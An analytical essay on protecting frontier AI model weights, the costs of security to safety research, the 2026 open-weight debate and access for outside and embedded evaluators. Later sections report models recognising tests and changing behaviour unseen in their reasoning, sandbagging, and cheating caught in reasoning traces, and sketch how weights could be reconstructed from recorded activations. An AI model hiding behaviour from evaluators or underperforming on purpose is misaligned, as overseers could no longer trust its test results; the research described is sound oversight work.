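Much safety research requires direct access to the weights. Interpretability researchers record what happens inside a model as it works, and others retrain a model to see whether a fault appears or goes away. The SL5 draft allows both kinds of work only inside the enclaves, where the rule about signed code applies. These conditions suit a settled method that researchers want to run many times, but they are a poor fit for exploratory work, which will make up more of the research if alignment is hard.

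Limits on outgoing data also make safety research harder. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording them all takes 3.2 megabytes per token. SL4's yearly limit for a 2-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes, so recordings from about 31,000 tokens, or some 23,000 words, would use it up. Researchers would have to analyse the data inside the enclave and take out only the results. Removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave saves capacity, but safety staff read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, so they would have to monitor it inside as well.

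In the earlier example of a nine-month lead, the developer could expect 4.8 months of safety work without protection, and 6.6 months with it, before a theft or the end of its lead. If protection slows safety research by more than about 27%, the developer gets less done in the 6.6 months than it would have in the 4.8. With a two-year lead, protection is worthwhile until the slowdown reaches about 57%. These figures assume that work cut short by a theft is worthless. If every month before a theft counts, the limit for the nine-month lead is only about 10%.

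A company can reduce the slowdown by approving safety staff's code first and giving them well-tested tools inside the enclave. It can also let them start on weaker models, though this would help less if alignment is hard because faults appear only in the strongest models. Enclaves also help safety research, because researchers can run experiments in them that would be reckless on a machine with an internet connection.

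Expensive protection can also distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains why Anthropic dropped an approach under which some test results would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally until it had much stronger protection. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a safety team's findings are less trustworthy if an unwelcome one could stop the company's main business.

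Secrecy creates a related problem for employees with concerns. If a company divides its work so that few people know all of it, a researcher may see one worrying result and never learn that another team has found the same. Staff who object could also look like security risks. The American government standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on advises companies to watch for insider threats partly through personnel records, because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. Someone who keeps arguing that a model is unsafe may show both signs. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets the company suspend a person's access when such signs appear.

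The standard calls for lawyers to help protect employees' privacy. A company could also appoint people with full clearance, outside the chain of command, to hear safety concerns. It could require their agreement before suspending a safety researcher who has raised a concern. Otherwise, faults could be hardest to report in the most closely guarded models.

### Brundage's answer to the security doomers

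Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for people who think that stopping theft by strong states is impossible or not worth the lost speed. He disagrees with them but finds their view reasonable. States will spend heavily to attack an important target. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about $1 billion. With rivals only months behind, a company could not accept a measure that halved its pace. Some measures could even destroy the advantage they are meant to protect, for instance by excluding the foreign researchers who helped to create it.

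He answers that companies need to protect only the weights of their few most important models from states, not every model and every secret. He expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. He focuses on weights because the files are large, few people need to handle them, and ideas become valuable only when someone uses them on real hardware to make better weights or get more out of existing ones. He hasn't yet seen an argument that a useful system with well-protected weights is impossible.

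Brundage gives two examples of security that works. Countries have protected nuclear weapons from theft while keeping them ready for use. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities protect secret keys that are worth billions of dollars and that billions of people rely on online. The second example is closer to AI because the keys are in regular use, but a key is tiny and does one fixed job, while researchers keep changing how they run a model. The size of model weights also protects them less now that a thief may be able to compress them heavily, though even a 20-gigabyte file is much harder to smuggle out than an idea.

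The strongest part of the reply may be that nobody knows how cheap good security could become. Single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, made companies safer and saved their staff trouble. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund work that every developer could share, especially confidential computing and published designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model but not copy it.

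Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect is similar. Brundage is more hopeful, but he is writing about what the whole industry could achieve with government help, so the two views are compatible. They do disagree about which part of security to put first. Karnofsky used to emphasise weights, but now doubts that they are the best priority and worries that Anthropic neglected ordinary improvements because of them.

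### When only the most careful developer pays

The earlier formula for the value of protection treated cost, C, as the same at every level of alignment difficulty. That is reasonable for money, but lost speed belongs with the side-harms, X(d), because its harm depends on how hard alignment is and on who else slows down.

Suppose protecting model weights slows a developer's research by 20% for a year. The developer starts three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. The table shows its lead over each a year later, measured as the time the rival would need to reach where the developer is then.

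| Who slows down by 20% | Lead over the American rival | Lead over the Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leading developer | 0.6 months | 6.6 months |
| All American developers | 3.75 months | 6.6 months |
| Everyone | 3.75 months | 11.25 months |

If the leader slows down alone, it loses most of its lead over domestic rivals. If a rival slows down too, that rival takes longer to catch up. The table leaves out theft and assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American models. If they learn much from distilling those models, a slowdown in America would slow them as well.

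If alignment is easy, slower development mostly means lower profits and later benefits, though a government may care about a shrinking lead over its rivals. If alignment is moderately hard, a developer that slows down alone loses time it needed for safety work. If alignment is very hard, a slowdown that everyone shares is useful because it gives researchers and governments more time. But if only the most careful developer slows down, the result could be worse than no slowdown, because a less careful company would probably build the dangerous model first.

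Anthropic gives this reason for not committing alone to its industry-wide recommendations, and adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's argument as a collective action problem. Karnofsky says some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity.

The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal. Another critic objected that AI companies could help create political support for slowing down by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

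In the same essay, Karnofsky said he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. The six-week delay that Amodei announced nine months later shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down a little by itself, but it was much shorter than the years Karnofsky thought state-proof security might take.

Common rules would spread the cost of security across companies. RAND reviewed how other high-risk industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, developed shared security standards. The bodies that set up those systems believed that market forces alone wouldn't produce enough protection, so they used rewards and penalties to change companies' financial incentives. Thiergart suggests rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for AI companies that reach a given security level. Faster permission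 to build could be especially attractive, because it would make up for some of the time that security takes.

### What to buy for every model

Karnofsky thinks a company should look for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". By that standard, many ordinary security measures are worthwhile for any private frontier model, while the most disruptive are worthwhile for only a few such models.

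| Measure | Main cost | Models that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on, quick updates, few copies of the weights | Staff time | Any private frontier model |
| Two-person approval for moving weights, practised plans for a break-in | Occasional delays | Any private frontier model |
| Limits on outgoing data | Engineering, and less room for large transfers | Any private frontier model, with tighter limits for more dangerous ones |
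| Confidential computing | High cost of development, lower cost of use | Most private frontier models, once chips support it |
| Signed code only, no outside network, top-tier vetting | Slower research and harder recruitment | Models that a leading state would make a top priority to steal |

Experts' views of the whole field give some support to starting with the cheap measures. When Gekker and colleagues asked which projects would achieve most for the effort, the top six included a shared library of security guidance, plans for responding to incidents, and better exchange of information about attacks. Confidential computing and tamper-proof weight modules both ranked high for importance but were not among the six. Standards for testing defences by attacking them came second, but that ranking calls for some caution because several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such tests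 and helped to design the interviews. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this in mind.

Cheap measures won't stop a leading intelligence service, so some models will still need the expensive ones. A company can limit how much these slow its research by keeping as much other work as possible out of the enclaves. Suppose the strictest rules halve the speed of whatever they cover. If they cover all research, it takes twice as long, which is the kind of slowdown that Brundage calls untenable. If they cover only a fifth, research takes 20% longer. That share will grow if more of the work comes to need direct access to the strongest model's weights, so the company would have to keep finding ways to do that work through an interface.

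## Open release and outside researchers' access to weights

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights and, if it doesn't, how heavily to guard them. It can publish many models and closely guard a few. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models and sells access to Gemini. Someone can therefore support strong protection for some weights without opposing open release, though people often assume otherwise.

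The two policies do conflict. Every published model near the frontier lowers r, the share of a theft's harm that would not happen without the theft, so one company's open release makes another company's security less valuable. The few models worth guarding also change over time, and one that warranted SL4 security in April may be no better than a freely downloadable model by the end of the year.

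Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that keeps a model private can still publish it later. A thief who publishes the weights early takes away the choice to wait, which is a reason to guard even the weights a developer means to release until it has finished testing them. As an invented example, suppose publication brings 1 unit of benefit a month, and three more months of testing have a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would do 100 units of harm. Waiting would forgo 3 units of benefit but avoid 5 units of harm on average.

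### The open letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

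The signatories argue on economic grounds that startups, universities and public institutions can build on a free model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition then lowers prices, and customers can't get locked in to one supplier.

They also warn against leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The US government's order of June 2026 strengthens this argument, because it led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide for 18 days. Anyone running a downloaded model would have kept access. Nobody can recall a published model, which is dangerous when criminals have it but also protects ordinary users from a company or government that wants to cut them off.

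On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more researchers will find more faults. Evidence supports both claims. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with an open model because closed ones had refused to help. Ladish's group could show how cheaply a thief can remove a model's refusals because Meta had published Llama 2. Rinberg's team also used open-weight models to test its method for detecting leaks. These outsiders worked without asking a developer for permission, so no developer could stop them from publishing an embarrassing result.

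The letter also points out that attackers can breach closed models, but that is at least as much a reason for better security as for openness. If a state steals a private model, the state's targets don't have that model to defend themselves with, but publishing it would make it available to every criminal too.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Waiting for such evidence works when a maker can withdraw its product, but by the time anyone demonstrates harm from a published model, copies are already on thousands of machines.

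Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia would sell considerably more chips to thousands of companies running their own models than to a handful of large AI developers, according to The State of AI, a news site. Microsoft sells closed models and also hosts open ones. But the signatories also include Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, nonprofits that have no commercial stake, according to the same site.

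### Anthropic's position

A few days later Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models, he argued, would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses. It also wouldn't address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models. The most dangerous of those might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

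Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it is aligned. They would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would benefit too.

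He agreed with much of the letter but doubted two of its claims about safety: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared wide access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

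Testing before release probably favors closed models over open ones. A closed model that can help with an attack might pass because its developer filters requests and closes accounts. An open model with the same abilities has no such protection once somebody downloads it, so it would fail a fair test of the whole system. Requiring models to pass before release would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models, unless their developers found a way to leave the dangerous abilities out. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which may help with this.

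Such a rule would suit Anthropic, which sells only closed models, because free models limit what it can charge. Before OpenAI signed the letter, 杨 wrote in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a Chinese financial news article, that OpenAI and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason for not signing. Each was worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI later signed despite having much the same interest as Anthropic, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed.

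### Waiting for the first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks only open models can truly belong to their users, and that this could decide whether people enter an age of powerful AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also thinks open release of ever more capable models probably can't last, but he would let that become clear by itself rather than spend political effort on a ban.

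He argues that societies hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first one, so early action is worth the political capital only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks AI takeover is such a case, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't think this applies to crime with open models, because a wave of expensive hacks would lead governments to act long before the internet collapsed. He expects small attacks to come before large ones even in biology. The median death toll of the non-state attacks in one list he consulted was zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

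Alexander himself raises the objection that attacks with biological weapons are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. Another objection is that a ban after a disaster would stop new releases but couldn't recall the weights already published, even if governments restricted large clusters of chips and punished people who used the model. Alexander's approach is much safer if the first model to cause a disaster is only slightly dangerous.

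Unlike the companies, Alexander has no model to sell, but he belongs to the community of AI safety advocates that some supporters of open weights suspect of being their real opponents. He says that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and that the few proposing policies that would make open models impossible see this as an unwanted side effect.

### How alignment difficulty changes the balance

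If alignment is easy, publishing weights mainly spreads a useful tool and makes misuse easier. Checks on concentrated power are most valuable in this case. Publication is a better check than theft because journalists and small countries get the model too, not only the best spies, though whoever has the most chips still gains the most.

If alignment is of intermediate difficulty, outside researchers may find faults that the developer missed. The developer can fix them in the next version but not in the copies people have already downloaded. Researchers can do much of this work on models well behind the frontier, which are less dangerous to publish because many equally good ones are available. They can't use these weaker models to find faults that appear only in the strongest ones.

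If alignment is hard, a developer could publish the weights of a model that nobody can control, and copies could run in places nobody knows about. Publication would also defeat any agreement that depends on monitoring every copy. Alexander argues that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if companies manage to align theirs, aligned AI will have six months to warn people and prepare. If they fail, keeping the weights private at least leaves someone able to switch the model off.

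A developer that doesn't know whether alignment will prove easy or hard could publish its weaker models and withhold the strongest until it understands them. Outside researchers would then need another way to study the strongest models, which the developer could provide in several ways without releasing the weights.

### What questions alone miss

In the simplest arrangement, outside researchers send a model prompts and read its answers, as customers do. This adds almost nothing to the risk of weight theft, although someone could use the answers to train another model (distillation). It lets researchers measure what the model can do and find prompts that get past its safeguards, but they can't see its internal calculations, retrain it or learn how its developer trained it.

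Seeing only a model's outputs is also a poor way to find out how it behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw no severe misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, researchers who looked inside Claude Mythos found it recognising tests and changing its behaviour with no trace of this in its written reasoning, so someone who read only its outputs would have missed it.

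Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test doesn't solve the problem, because the question itself suggests a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that a model's explanations don't always match the calculations behind its behaviour. A poster on the same work, by Nguyen, in *probing and steering evaluation awareness*, describes an alternative that the researchers tried on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They gave it prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use, and recorded the numbers inside the model as it read each one. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A standard probe of this kind calculates:

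probability that the prompt is a test = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of recorded numbers, the researchers fit w and b to examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe also worked on sets of prompts that weren't used to fit it. The model represented some of Apollo's own deception tests as more like tests than real use. The researchers also used a set of questions about dangerous knowledge to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. They recovered part of the hidden ability by weakening the internal features linked to being tested.

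They could do this without anyone's permission because Meta had published the weights. The result may not carry over to frontier models, and outsiders can't easily check because the best of those are private. But both experiments only required researchers to read and change the numbers inside a running model, which a developer can allow on its own machines without giving them a copy.

Some developers give evaluators slightly more access than customers get. In 2025 OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's reasoning, which customers can't see in full. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of this reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their best internal models with the raw reasoning. Such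 access still adds little risk to the weights, but raw reasoning is especially useful for distillation. Raw reasoning will also become less informative to evaluators as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

### Studying a model on its developer's machines

A developer could also give outsiders the kind of restricted interface that RAND recommends for a company's own researchers. The developer's server would run an outsider's analysis program on the model and return only the result, or retrain a copy of the model on examples the outsider supplies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposed access of this general kind in 2024.

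Researchers could use such an interface to train probes, weaken internal features and measure how much retraining it takes to remove a safeguard. They couldn't easily use methods the interface's designers hadn't thought of, or export large recordings to look for unexpected patterns.

Those recordings can also give away weights. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y:

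y = Wx

Someone who knows enough different pairs of x and y can solve these equations for W. If each list has 16,000 numbers, 16,000 suitable pairs are enough. At two bytes per number, the pairs take up about 1 gigabyte and the table itself takes up half a gigabyte. Stealing weights this way therefore takes at least as much data as copying them, so a limit on outgoing data slows both methods.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance could train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing needs to protect both sides' privacy. A trusted execution environment could in principle do this by running the test where the evaluator can't read the weights and the developer can't read the questions.

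Researchers visiting a secure site, such as RAND's room of computers with no outside connection, can try almost any experiment on the finished model, including ones nobody planned. But they can't consult colleagues elsewhere, and staff must check any tools they bring before they can use them with the model. The main added risk is a disloyal visitor, who might smuggle out a small storage device or learn how the defences work. Vetting reduces that risk but excludes some of the foreign and independent researchers whom the arrangement is supposed to help.

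In practice, evaluators often get less than any of this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access for rigorous tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even full access to a finished model doesn't show outsiders how the company made it or uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the July incidents support it.

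In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that this access had begun for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

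Embedded evaluators increase the risk that a company's methods will leak more than the risk that its weights will. They can do most of their work without permission to copy a weight file, so they needn't be among the 20 or so people who have that permission. But to judge a training run they have to see the data, the rewards and the results, which Apollo Research describes as some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. An evaluator who works at several rival companies gets better at spotting faults, but also learns each company's ideas.

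The first results show that such access is useful but limited. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

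In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it also disagreed with the company on a point that matters for any policy with triggers, because it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached this view using a private version of the company's report and extensive unpublished data.

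Readers can't fully check METR's estimate of the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Protecting the company's methods therefore makes its safety harder to verify. For now the public has to trust METR, though a second evaluator with the same access could check its work without anything becoming public.

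Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end the access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's disagreement about the threshold, published seven weeks later, is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic. But it doesn't answer the objection that METR lacks authority, which only a law could give it.

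OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

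Embedded evaluators could also settle some of the dispute about how well the companies guard their weights. They could find out how many people can copy the files, and whether there are exceptions to the rule that two people must approve access. But METR's first assessment at Anthropic was about the speed of research, and OpenAI's first four are about alignment and safeguards. The public would not learn from any of these whether either company has reached SL3.
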